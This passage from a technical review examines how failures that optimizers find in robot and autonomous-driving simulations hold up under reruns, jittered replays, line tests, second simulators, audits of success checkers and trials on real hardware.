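Here x is the original, x′ the altered version and y the wrong label. The expectation E averages over random transformations t, such as rotations and changes in lighting, and d measures how visible the alteration is. At each step, the optimizer draws new transformations and adjusts x′ to do better on them. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, this work opened a new line of research on physical attacks.

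Athalye and colleagues tested 200 altered three-dimensional objects in simulation. On average, the classifier gave them the intended wrong label in 83.4% of random views. The researchers then printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. They also found that an alteration generally had to be larger to work across a wider range of transformations.

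The same relationship holds for a robot. With no systematic shift, the reproduction-rate formula gives a rate of 95% when m/s = 1.645, which is a margin of 0.49 when s is 0.3. At β = 3, the most likely scenario with at least this margin has about one fifth the likelihood of the most likely failure, since exp(−3 × 0.49 − ½ × 0.49²) ≈ 0.20.

| Physical deviation s | Margin needed for 95% | Likelihood compared with the likeliest failure (β = 3) |
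|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1/1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 1/5 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 1/31 |
| 1.0 | 1.64 | about 1/540 |

A more careful bench setup therefore makes it possible to test more likely failures. Cutting the deviation from 0.6 to 0.3 makes the best usable failure about six times as likely.

Maximizing the product of likelihood and reproduction rate can still select a failure that often doesn't reproduce. At β = 3 and s = 0.3, the product peaks at a distance of 2.96, slightly outside the failure region, where the failure recurs only about 45% of the time. Moving deeper would raise the reproduction rate, but likelihood would fall faster. With s = 0.1, the reproduction rate at the peak is about 83%. Requiring a minimum reproduction rate avoids this problem, and unlike λ, the minimum doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

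An averaged objective also gives very low scores to failures in small regions. In the earlier example with 100 parameters, the failure at the centre of a ball almost never recurred, although it had the largest possible margin in its region. A severity reward could still favour such a failure.

Each evaluation now needs several simulations, and an optimizer that compares many candidates will favour those that happened to fail more often by chance. A scenario that truly fails 70% of the time has a 0.8% chance of failing in at least 19 of 20 replays. Among 1,000 such scenarios, about eight would appear to meet a 95% requirement. Replaying the final candidate with new random changes removes this bias. Athalye and colleagues likewise chose their final three-dimensional examples using 100 transformations not used during the optimization.

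The simulated changes also have to resemble the real ones. Athalye and colleagues say that capturing the true distribution would require a perfect model of all the physics, so they used an approximation, which included 3D printer colour errors because they had noticed that colours varied between prints. Random changes around an incorrect setting don't correct the setting. If the real robot is more forgiving than the simulation by a constant 0.49 standard deviations, a failure that appears to recur 95% of the time in simulation recurs only half the time on the robot.

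### Sampling many failures instead of one

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, argue that looking only for the most severe or the likeliest failure gives an incomplete picture of a system. Their method draws a varied set of failures and repairs the policy as it goes. It samples each scenario z with a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−τ[J* − J(z)]₊),

where p is the assumed distribution of conditions, J is the cost of the run and J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure. The bracket [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and eˣ − 1 if it is negative. The number τ controls how strongly cost affects the sampling.

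The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of policies and a set of scenarios from their starting distributions.
2. Raise τ, which moves gradually from near 0 to near 1 over the course of the run.
3. Sample new policies that stay close to the original but have a low cost on the current scenarios.
4. Sample new scenarios that are likely and have a high cost for the current policies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the best policy and the latest scenarios.

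Early on, τ is low, so the samples can spread across ordinary conditions and are less likely to all settle in one failure region. The paper's formula and settings give τ = 1 − exp(−5i/N) in round i of N, so over ten rounds τ rises from about 0.39 in the first to 0.92 in the fifth and 0.99 in the last. Resampling the scenarios in every round matters because a repaired policy may no longer fail where the old one did. One can leave out step 3 to examine a policy without changing it.

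RADIUM samples scenarios using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes random steps through the space and accepts or rejects each one so that scenarios eventually appear with the intended frequencies. One version also follows the gradient of the cost, so it needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in conditions affects the cost. The proof that this version converges quickly assumes a smooth cost. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for rigid contact, where many manipulation failures occur.

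RADIUM gives only a small reward for depth. At τ = 1, the exponential factor equals 1 on the boundary and cannot exceed e, or about 2.7, however severe the failure. At β = 3, moving to a margin of 1 makes a scenario 33 times less likely, so the extra weight is far too small to offset the drop in likelihood.

The failures in the sample should therefore resemble random failures and recur in about 76% of replays at β = 3 and s = 0.3. Sampling removes the brittleness caused by optimization, but some brittleness remains because failures are rare.

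The sample can also contain many successes, because scenarios just short of failure are more common and keep some of their weight. The share of successes depends on the scale of the cost. If the cost rises by 1 per standard deviation towards a boundary at β = 3, about 2% of the samples fail, compared with about 83% if it rises by 10.

Dawson and colleagues argue that the random noise in the sampling helps avoid failures caused only by quirks in the simulator. They don't test this separately, but it is plausible for narrow quirks. Suppose a pocket of failures contains one thousandth of the total failure probability and comes slightly closer to the mean than the main failure region. An optimizer would return a failure from the pocket, while an ideal sampler would draw one from it about once in a thousand failures. Sampling doesn't protect against a quirk that affects a wide range of conditions,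 such as friction that is too low throughout the simulation.

### Searching for the boundary on purpose

Riccio and Tonella's boundary-seeking tool, DeepJanus, does not reward deeper failures. It measures how well the system performs on each input in a pair, with positive values for a pass and negative values for a failure. For a simulated car that has to stay in its lane, the value is half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the centre. The tool multiplies the two values and minimizes the result, but if one input passes and the other fails, it sets the result to −1, however bad the failure is.

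If both inputs fail, the product is positive and grows with the severity of the failures, so the search moves back towards the boundary. A second objective rewards pairs that differ from those already found and penalizes distance between the two inputs in a pair. Together, the objectives produce pairs of similar inputs spread along the boundary.

The failing case in such a pair is a poor choice for a hardware replay because its margin is at most the distance between the two cases. If the gripper succeeds with a box 5.0 mm off centre and fails at 5.2 mm, the margin is at most 0.2 mm. But the pair shows where the safe range ends, which a deep failure does not. An engineer could use it to decide that the robot should reposition any box more than 4 mm off centre before grasping it.

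The pairs also show whether a policy fails under conditions it should handle. Riccio and Tonella compared the failing roads with American design guidelines, which set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. Only 1 of the 142 failing roads for a well-trained driving network met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for a poorly trained one. The better network's boundary therefore lay almost entirely among roads with curves too sharp to meet the guideline.

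People could see the difference too. Riccio and Tonella showed pairs of raters one road from each network's boundary and asked which was easier to drive. Both raters chose the weaker network's road in 79 of 100 comparisons and the other road in only 9.

A search for deeper failures can also start from a boundary pair, continuing in a straight line from the passing scenario through the failing one and into the failure region. If the line crosses a flat boundary at a right angle, going 0.49 standard deviations past the boundary gives a 95% reproduction rate at s = 0.3. If the line is tilted 60° from the perpendicular, the same step gives only half the margin and a rate of about 79%.

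### Extreme failures and familiar ones

Without a likelihood term, a reward for margin or severity drives the search to the limits of the allowed ranges. In the static model with 8 newtons per finger, the largest shortfall in grip within Kim's ranges occurs with a 2 kg box and a friction coefficient of 0.05. The fingers can then support only 0.8 newtons of the box's 19.6-newton weight. Any robot with the same grip force will fail in this case whatever its policy does, so the failure gives no information about the policy.

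A likelihood term doesn't always prevent this. Under a normal distribution, each further step from the mean carries a larger penalty than the last, so the penalty eventually outweighs a constant reward for margin. Under an exponential distribution, every step carries the same penalty, so the search stays on the boundary if the reward per step is smaller than the penalty and goes all the way to the limit if it is larger. Searching for the likeliest scenario that meets a required reproduction rate avoids both outcomes because margin beyond the requirement adds no reward.

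Engineers may also already know about the deep failures. A gripper's data sheet lists its maximum load, and developers will usually have noticed if a policy fails whenever the camera is in the wrong place. In the flight study, many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues note that some cases may differ only slightly. The 4,394 failures could therefore represent far fewer faults. Dawson and colleagues add that retraining a policy on mostly similar failures can overfit it to those cases.

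Excluding a known problem from the search creates a new limit where the optimizer can end up. If a policy fails with boxes above 0.9 kg and the engineer limits the search to boxes of at most 1 kg, a search that rewards exceeding the failure threshold by as much mass as possible will return a box of exactly 1 kg. Rewarding difference from earlier failures, as DeepJanus does, can move the search to other conditions, but only if the measure of difference doesn't count another heavy box in a new position as a new kind of failure.

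## How can one measure whether a found failure is brittle?

Whatever its objective, a scenario search usually reports a failure as one scenario and one failed run. That run doesn't show how often the scenario fails or how far it is from one that succeeds. An engineer can learn a good deal about both in simulation. The first check, and the one that takes the least work, is to rerun the scenario unchanged.

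### Exact reruns

An exact rerun keeps every setting, including the random seeds. In a deterministic simulator it always gives the same result, so the engineer also needs runs with new seeds to measure the randomness in the policy. Some simulators give different results even with fixed seeds. Software testers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail without any change to the test or the tested system.

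The most detailed measurements come from simulated driving. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 benchmark scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. The driving policy was a neural network that they judged to be deterministic. Results differed between runs in 40 scenarios (31.3%), which they call potentially flaky. They found no flaky scenarios among 200 in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, but those scenarios were also simpler and used a different driving policy.

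Osikowicz and colleagues counted violations of eight rules in each run, such as collisions and running red lights, and labeled a scenario potentially flaky if any count changed between runs. A scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in one run and two in the next therefore gets this label, although the car fails both times, so these figures don't measure how often a pass became a failure. Ten runs can also miss rare failures. A scenario that fails in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

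A follow-up by the same team, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the causes. This time 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, compared with 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive. The team also compared sensor readings and driving commands across repeated runs to find where they first differed. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore attribute most of the divergence to how the simulator sets up a scenario. Yet 124 of the 220 scenarios had the same violation counts in all ten runs, so the differences often did not affect the score.

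Flaky scenarios may tend to have small margins, but neither study measured margin, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes crossed safely, sometimes hit another car and sometimes got stuck. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight differences in vehicle positions grew until they changed the outcome, as would happen near a failure boundary. In the scenario with the most varied results, however, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, and a faulty collision sensor counted anywhere from zero to five collisions. Because that variation came from a software bug, it can't be used to infer the margin.

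In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) distinguish changes in the verdict from changes in the score. They ran random scenarios ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving system, checking up to four requirements. Depending on the combination and the requirement, between 0% and 74% of scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

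For 12 of the 17 pairs of setup and requirement, at least one scenario's score varied across the full range of the scale. A scenario whose score varies this much could still be close to the boundary between passing and failing. Near the friction limit, for example, a robot may either hold a box or drop it, and the two outcomes get very different scores. Amini and colleagues don't report how far the scenarios were from a boundary, so we can't tell from their data whether these scenarios were close to one.

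Of 40 flaky scenarios reviewed on video, 28 had runs that differed in ordinary ways, such as whether the car hit another vehicle. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. Only one scenario broke the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. Discarding physically impossible runs would therefore have removed very little of the flakiness.

### Selection by luck

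A failure can disappear on a rerun even when no decision boundary is nearby. Suppose a search runs 10,000 scenarios once each. In 9,900 of them the policy fails 2% of the time, and in the other 100 it fails 90% of the time. The search finds about 198 failures among the 9,900 and 90 among the other 100. If an engineer reruns all 288, only about 4 of the 198 and 81 of the 90 fail again, so the reproduction rate is about 30%.

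The disappearance of 70% of the failures doesn't show that the search had stopped at the failure boundary. The 198 scenarios could all lie far from it, in a region where the policy fails 2% of the time wherever the box is, so moving the box slightly wouldn't change the failure rate. In that case, these scenarios entered the list because the policy had a bad run, and most of them left it because the next run was normal.

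Rerunning each failure once removes most of this effect. Of the 85 scenarios that fail twice, about 81 come from the bad group, and about 86% of the 85 would fail a third time. The 288 extra runs make the search less than 3% longer.

Extra runs can also make the problem worse if the search keeps only the worst result. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each scenario once with one that ran each scenario ten times and kept the lowest score. With Pylot, a modular driving system, the number of scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle rose from 19 with single runs to 66 with ten. They count the increase as better performance, which is reasonable if the aim is to find anything that can go wrong.

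Keeping the worst result from repeated runs is a poor way to find failures that recur. In the example with 10,000 scenarios, doing this with ten runs per scenario would flag about 1,810 of the reliable scenarios and all 100 bad ones. Only about 7% of the flagged scenarios would fail on the next run. Requiring at least five failures in ten runs would keep practically all of the bad scenarios and none of the reliable ones.

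Chance can also affect where an optimizer searches next. Many methods generate new scenarios by slightly changing those with the worst scores. After a chance failure, such a method next tests variations of a scenario where the policy normally succeeds.

### Jittered replay

If a scenario keeps failing in exact reruns, the next step is to test whether it still fails when someone sets it up slightly wrong. A jittered replay does this by adding small random errors, like those in an averaged objective, but only to failures the search has already found. To match these errors to those in a physical setup, someone could place a box on the same mark 20 times and measure how much its position and angle vary. Friction and timing must be measured separately.

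Suppose one found failure recurs in 24 of 50 jittered replays and another in 48 of 50. The 95% confidence intervals for their recurrence rates are about 35% to 61% and 87% to 99%, so 50 replays are enough to tell them apart.

The reproduction-rate formula converts these rates into margins. Its systematic shift is zero here because the errors are centred on the simulated scenario. If only the box's position varies, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, a rate of 24 in 50 implies a margin of at most about 0.6 mm, and 48 in 50 implies one between about 2.2 and 4.6 mm. These estimates assume a flat boundary and describe the simulated one, which may differ in position from the real robot's.

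Engineers should report the size of the errors along with the rate, because errors that are too large can make almost any failure look brittle.

At a flat boundary, a scenario that always fails when unchanged can't have a true jittered rate below 50%, since at least half of the random errors leave it in the failure region. If only 10 of 50 replays fail, the interval runs from 11% to 33%, which rules out a flat boundary. The scenario must lie in a thin strip, a sharp corner or a small pocket. Comparing exact and jittered replays can therefore separate several explanations:

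| Exact reruns that fail (new seeds) | Jittered replays that fail | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | margin larger than the physical deviation |
| 50 of 50 | 24 of 50 | scenario at or very near an edge |
| 50 of 50 | 3 of 50 | small pocket or thin strip |
| 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | random policy, either at a gradual boundary or equally unreliable all around |
| 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 | an unlucky run in a scenario that normally succeeds |

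Replaying one failure fifty times measures how brittle that failure is, but comparing a search with random trials requires many failures of each kind. For a boundary at 3 standard deviations, the reproduction rates given earlier were 76% for random failures and 50% for the most likely ones. At those rates, replaying about 53 independent failures of each kind once each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

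Collecting the random failures takes most of the effort. At a rate of one failure per 741 trials, finding 53 failures would take about 39,000 simulated trials, or about 18 hours on one workstation at the speed Kim reported for pick-and-place.

### The line test

Jittered replay shows how often a failure recurs, but not which changes prevent it. To find those changes, an engineer can simulate evenly spaced points along a straight line that runs from normal conditions through the found scenario and beyond it. If the scenario is just past the edge of a large failure region, the robot keeps failing at points further out and soon succeeds at points closer to normal. If the scenario is in a small pocket, the robot succeeds at points in both directions.

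The gripper needs a friction coefficient of 0.307 to hold a 0.5 kg box. Normal friction is 0.50, and the search has found that the gripper drops the box at 0.30. When friction is varied in steps of 0.02, the gripper holds the box at 0.32 and every higher value, and drops it at 0.28 and every lower value, so the found failure is at the edge of a range of failures. Testing the midpoint between 0.30 and 0.32, then repeatedly halving the remaining interval, locates the boundary to within 0.001 in five runs.

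Testing along one line through the parameter space is often not enough to tell whether a failure is brittle. Suppose a sideways push knocks the box out only if it is stronger than 3 newtons and arrives while the fingers are closing, between 1.20 and 1.24 seconds into the attempt. The search finds a push of 3.5 newtons at 1.22 seconds. When the engineer varies only the force, the box stays in the gripper at 2.9 newtons and falls at 4, 5 and 6 newtons, which looks like the edge of a broad region. When the engineer varies only the timing, the box stays in the gripper at both 1.18 and 1.26 seconds. The failure region is a strip only 40 milliseconds wide. If the timing error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the failure recurs in only about 68% of replays at that force.

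The margin is the shortest distance from the failure to a success in any direction, so the distance to the nearest success along any one line is an upper limit on the margin. This limit can be much larger than the margin. With 100 parameters and a flat boundary, a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so only about a tenth of each step leads towards it and the distance is typically at least ten times the margin.

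The line towards normal conditions gives a much tighter limit on the margin when the failure is the most likely one. If the conditions follow a standard normal distribution and the boundary is flat, the line crosses the boundary at a right angle, so the distance along it to the boundary equals the margin. For failures from other searches, the engineer can also vary each condition separately, starting with those that are hardest to control on the bench.

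If the policy is stochastic, a single run at each point could produce false pockets. The engineer then has to repeat the simulation at each point and look for where the failure rate crosses 50%. Twenty runs at each of ten points take 200 simulations. A failure rate that stays at 50% along the whole line suggests that the policy is generally unreliable, while one that rises from 10% to 90% indicates a gradual boundary.

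### What a second simulator adds

A failure can survive all of these tests and still depend on a quirk of the simulator. One way to check is to run the scenario in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, a search that includes this check. MultiSim varies the angles and lengths of road segments to make a lane-keeping system leave its lane. It simulates each road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of the lane in both, by similar amounts.

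The MultiSim study tested three driving systems with three simulators, BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. Each failure MultiSim found was rerun five times in the simulator that the search had not used, and counted as valid only if the driving system failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results, and 47% for searches in one simulator.

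The comparison with single-simulator searches is not quite even. Those searches left two simulators unused, and Sorokin and colleagues checked each failure in both, requiring it to recur in every run. If a failure had an independent 70% chance of passing the check in each simulator, it would have only a 49% chance of passing in both. The real chances are unlikely to be independent, but the stricter test could still explain part of the gap.

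The results also depended on the pair of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one driving system but only 25% for another. The share of failures that recur in another simulator therefore depends on more than the search method.

Disagreement between simulators can be a sign of a small margin. If the failure boundary differs slightly between two simulators, a scenario just past the boundary in one may succeed in the other, while a deeper failure occurs in both. But a difference as large as the gap between the best friction settings for Acosta and colleagues' cube tosses could reverse even the drop at a friction of 0.20, which almost always recurs in jittered replays.

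Sorokin and colleagues list flakiness, simulator bugs and poor synchronization as other possible causes of disagreement. Differences in the rendered images can also change how the policy steers. Even a road that fails 90% of the time in the third simulator would pass their five-run check only 59% of the time. They don't analyse margin, so their figures don't show how many of the invalid failures were close to a boundary.

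When a failure does not recur in a second simulator, jittered replay in the original simulator helps narrow down why. If the failure recurs in 48 of 50 jittered replays in the original but never in the second simulator, a small margin is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The simulators must differ by more than the jitter, and one may have a defect. If only 24 of 50 replays fail, a slight difference between the simulators would be enough to explain the disagreement, but a defect could still be involved.

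Agreement between two simulators is also limited evidence that a failure is robust. Donkey and Udacity both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics, so they may share errors. And a search for the likeliest failure in both simulators would still return a point on a boundary. For example, if the two failure boundaries are flat, parallel, and 3.0 and 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, the likeliest shared failure is at 3.2, with a margin of 0.2 in one simulator and none in the other. MultiSim partly avoids this problem because it rewards larger deviations from the lane instead of likelihood.

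### Boundaries that come from the success checker

Reruns, jittered replays and line tests all rely on the same success checker, the code that decides whether an attempt passed. If the checker is wrong, these tests can measure the distance to a boundary that has no physical meaning.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers of 142 tasks in three simulated manipulation benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with the checker's code and proposed situations the checker might misjudge. The system then recreated these situations in simulation, ran the original checker, and had a separate model judge images of the scene. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. In 40 cases the checker accepted an attempt that didn't satisfy the instruction, and in 21 it rejected one that did.

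One task asks the robot to put a stapler on a mat. In one run, π0.5 placed it there and let go, but the checker recorded a failure because the stapler was turned by 5°, although the instruction doesn't mention the angle. Suppose the checker's limit were 4°. A search for the smallest disturbance that causes a failure could return a stapler turned by 4.1°. About half of the jittered replays would then pass, and the line test would show a clean edge at 4°. Both results would look like a brittle failure of the policy, even though the stapler is on the mat on both sides of the edge.

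A faulty checker can also make a false failure look robust. The original checker counted no successes for Evo-1, another robot policy, on the stapler task, but the repaired checker accepted most of its attempts. If the policy normally leaves the stapler well outside the permitted angle, the false failure will recur no matter how carefully someone varies the setup.

A checker can also count real failures as successes, which hides them from the search. In a task that requires ringing a bell, the original checker accepted attempts in which the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. With the repaired checker, the success rate of a policy called X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, so a search using the original checker would have missed most of the policy's failures.

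Across all tasks, the effect was smaller. When Song and colleagues scored the same attempts with the original and repaired checkers, at most 9.1% of any policy's verdicts changed, and the policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks. But a scenario search doesn't sample attempts evenly. If a faulty rule rejects attempts under nearly normal conditions, a search for likely failures may return those attempts first.

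Even a correct checker may use an arbitrary limit. An engineer can test how much the limit matters by saving the measured result of each replay and scoring it again with a different limit. Suppose a robot has to place a box within 3 cm of a target, and in jittered replays the final distance averages 3 cm with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm. About 25 of 50 replays fail, but only two or three would fail with a limit of 3.5 cm. If the boxes had instead fallen on the floor half a metre away, those replays would fail under either limit.

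Changing the limit doesn't reveal a rule that shouldn't exist, such as the one about the stapler's angle. Finding such rules requires comparing the checker with the instruction and looking at the failed attempts. The simulation should also continue after the checker accepts an attempt. Song and colleagues found a checker that accepted a stack of blocks while it was already toppling, and their repaired version requires success to last for one second.

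## What happened when optimizer-found failures were tried on real robots?

Researchers have tried optimizer-found failures on robot arms, a rover, a four-legged robot and a model car, and most of the failures they report recurred. These trials test whether a failure found in simulation also happens in reality, which simulated tests can't establish even when they show that the failure survives small changes to the scenario. Recurrence doesn't prove that the failures had large margins, because the real robot may just be more prone to fail than the simulated one.

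### Object shapes that defeat a policy

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. The method moves a few control points on a 3D model and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow. It simulates the policy on each new shape from many random starting poses, keeps the shapes with the lowest average success, and changes those further. Because success is averaged over poses, the search should favour shapes that cause failures from many of them.

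For the hardware test, the team 3D-printed two deformed versions of a USB plug, here called A and B. An xArm 6 robot arm tried to insert each one 40 times. The table gives success rates for the original policy and for versions trained further on one of the deformed plugs.

| Plug and policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original plug, original policy | 96% | 90% |
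| Plug A, original policy | 25% | 22.5% |
| Plug B, original policy | 45% | 55% |
| Plug A, policy trained on plug A | 87.8% | 90% |
| Plug B, policy trained on plug B | 93.8% | 82.5% |

A Franka arm also tried to pick up a deformed mustard bottle and a deformed screwdriver, 20 times each. Success fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver. Chance alone would produce a drop as large as either of these less than once in 200 comparisons.

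The policy recovered after further training, which shows that the deformed plugs still fit the socket. The policy therefore caused these failures, since the task was physically possible. A search for extreme failures might instead return impossible tasks, such as lifting a load too heavy for the gripper.

The policy sometimes succeeded on every deformed object. With plug B, the arm failed in 18 of 40 attempts, so an engineer who tried it only once would have had a 55% chance of seeing no failure. With plug A, it failed in 31 of 40. If these attempts started from poses as varied as those in the simulation, a new random pose would lead to failure about 78% of the time, so most of the plug A failures can't have depended on an exact pose. The plug B failures are much weaker evidence of this, because the arm would succeed from a new random pose more often than not. About four of those 18 failures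 would probably have happened with the original plug too.

If a shape counts as a failure when the policy fails on it more than half the time, plug A stayed on the same side of the failure boundary, failing 75% of the time in simulation and 77.5% on the robot. Plug B crossed the boundary, going from 55% to 45%. Plug B also crossed the threshold used by Goel and colleagues, who count a failure as catastrophic if success drops by more than half. It lowered success by 53% in simulation but by only 39% on the robot, while plug A lowered it by about 75% in both.

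This is the pattern to expect if plug B had a small margin and plug A a larger one. But with 40 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for plug B's real failure rate runs from 31% to 60%, so plug B may not have crossed the boundary.

Shapes that defeat a policy may not be especially rare. In simulated grasping of 22 objects, the full method lowered success by 76% on average, and random changes to the same control points, without an optimizer, still lowered it by 65%. Both figures are for the worst shapes found, so they don't measure how much a typical deformation would lower success.

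Goel and colleagues also ran a version of the search that limits how far the control points can move on average. It lowered simulated success at inserting the plug by 61%, compared with 74% without the limit. This version keeps lowering success until it reaches the limit, whereas a search for the smallest harmful change would stop at the boundary.

### Grasps that need more force

In *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) altered the shapes of objects to make them harder to grasp. Their three methods kept each shape similar to the original but lowered a reliability score for two-fingered grasps by 11% to 36%, depending on the method and the type of object. They 3D-printed some of the objects and report that physical tests confirmed the effect for all three methods.

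In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) deformed objects to make one chosen grasp fail, rather than to make the whole object hard to pick up. Their objective combines the weight the grasp can hold for a given force with the size of the disturbance it can resist. The search keeps minimizing this objective after the grasp has started to fail, so it favors failures further past that point.

The team printed a lotion bottle and a soup can, each in its original and deformed shapes, and added lead balls to bring every object to 1 kg. At a grip force of 30 newtons, a two-fingered gripper lifted the original bottle but dropped the deformed one. At 20 newtons, it lifted the original can but dropped the deformed one. The paper reports a single outcome for each object.

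The simulation gives an idea of how deep these two failures were. The deformed bottle needed 32.8 newtons, only 2.8 more than the gripper applied. The deformed can needed 32.0 newtons, which is 12 more than the gripper applied. If the force needed is inversely proportional to friction, raising the simulated friction coefficient from 0.60 to about 0.66 would have saved the bottle, whereas the can would have needed about 0.96. (These forces describe each object as a whole, so the grasp used on the robot may have needed somewhat more or less.)

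If friction varied between replays with a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier examples, and did not shift systematically, the robot would drop the bottle again in about 97% of replays and the can in practically all of them. If the standard deviation were 0.064, as it was on the polyurethane plate, the rate for the bottle would fall to about 81%. One drop of each object is consistent with all of these rates.

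The choice of objects also matters. In simulation with a two-finger gripper, 6 of the 20 objects needed less force after deformation than before. Both printed objects came from the other 14, where the deformation had worked.

### Noise in a rover's camera images

Disturbances added in software avoid most of the physical deviation that comes with shapes and grips, because a computer can apply the same change every time.

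In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track. A neural network steers it using images from a front camera. They searched for noise patterns that would change the steering command as much as possible while altering few pixels. Each pattern had at most ten circular patches and covered less than 10% of the image.

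The search scores a pattern by applying it to 51 still images of different driving situations and measuring how much the network's output changes. Because the search doesn't simulate any driving, the score doesn't measure whether the rover leaves the track, and the search has no failure boundary at which to stop.

The team ran the patterns in a driving simulation only afterwards. In a typical search, 70% of the final patterns made the simulated rover leave the track. From 600 patterns, the team chose 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. Of the 30 failures, ten happened quickly, ten took longer and ten took longest. The other 30 patterns covered low, medium and high numbers of altered pixels.

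Sohail and colleagues ran each pattern once on the real rover and twice in simulation. They compared each simulated run with the real run of the same pattern, for a total of 120 comparisons.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 (95%) recurred on the real rover. But the rover failed in 86 of the 120 comparisons (72%), so random predictions of failure would have been right about 72% of the time. The simulation still provided some information, since the rover failed in only 47% of the comparisons where the simulation had shown no failure. The noise probably caused most of the real failures, since the team made the rover complete two laps without noise after every recharge.

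The base rate also depends on how the team selected the patterns. If 70% of them had failed in simulation instead of half, the same recurrence rates would have produced real failures in about 81% of comparisons. A precision of 95% would then improve even less on random predictions.

A simulated success became a real failure in 28 comparisons, and the reverse happened in only 3. The difference in tracks could explain this imbalance. The simulated track was a large oval with long straight sections, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues note that the real rover spent more of each lap close to the edge and had less room to recover.

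In the reproduction-rate formula, the tighter track corresponds to a positive shift b. If b were 1.645 times the physical deviation s, a failure with no margin would recur 95% of the time. With the same shift, a pattern that was 1.7 times s short of the boundary in simulation would make the real rover fail about 47% of the time. The results in the table could therefore come from 30 failures exactly on the simulated boundary and 30 successes somewhat short of it. Much deeper failures could also produce a precision of 95%, so we can't infer the margin from the precision.

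The evidence is also weaker than 120 independent comparisons would be, because the comparisons come from only 60 real runs. At least one pattern must have given different results in its two simulated runs, since 61 is odd. If two out of about 30 failing patterns did not recur, the 95% interval for the recurrence rate would run from 79% to 98%.

The time to failure might have helped separate shallow failures from deep ones. A pattern that makes the rover leave the track almost at once probably disturbs the steering more than one that takes most of a lap. Among patterns that caused a failure in both simulation and reality, the simulated and real times had a correlation of 0.62, so those that caused quick failures in simulation tended to do so in reality. The position of the first tight bend would also affect the time.

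Sohail and colleagues report a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for this correlation, which is consistent with treating 58 pairs of times as independent. But each real run appears in up to two pairs, so it is fairer to count about 29 independent patterns. That gives a p-value of roughly 0.0004, so a correlation this strong would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The published results combine the quick, medium and slow failures, so they don't show whether the slow ones recurred less often. Separate figures would probably not have answered this either, because there were only three comparisons in which a simulated failure did not recur.

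### False readings on a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. A team had used this controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves, and it rarely failed on real terrain.

The attacker is a second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning. Fifty times a second, it receives the robot's state and chooses an error in the robot's estimate of its orientation, a walking command and, in simulation, forces on the feet. Training penalizes it for every moment the robot stays up and rewards it for making the robot tilt, shake or overload its motors. Each disturbance has a maximum size, but the attacker gets no extra reward for using smaller ones.

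With this objective alone, the attacks tended to jump between the largest allowed values in opposite directions. Real orientation errors don't change sign that often, so Shi and colleagues considered such attacks unrealistic. They added a penalty on the attacker's network weights that limits how sharply its output can change when the robot's state changes. A separate rule limits each disturbance's change per step to 10% of its maximum, so going from zero to the maximum takes at least 0.2 seconds.

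The smoothing was meant to add realism, but it may also have made the failures easier to reproduce. An attack that has to reverse direction at exactly the right moment in a stride would probably be more sensitive to timing.

On the real robot, the team applied only the orientation errors and the walking commands. They left out the forces because they could not replicate them accurately. This makes the comparison with simulation cleaner but also removes the disturbance most likely to reveal a problem with reproducing the simulated failures.

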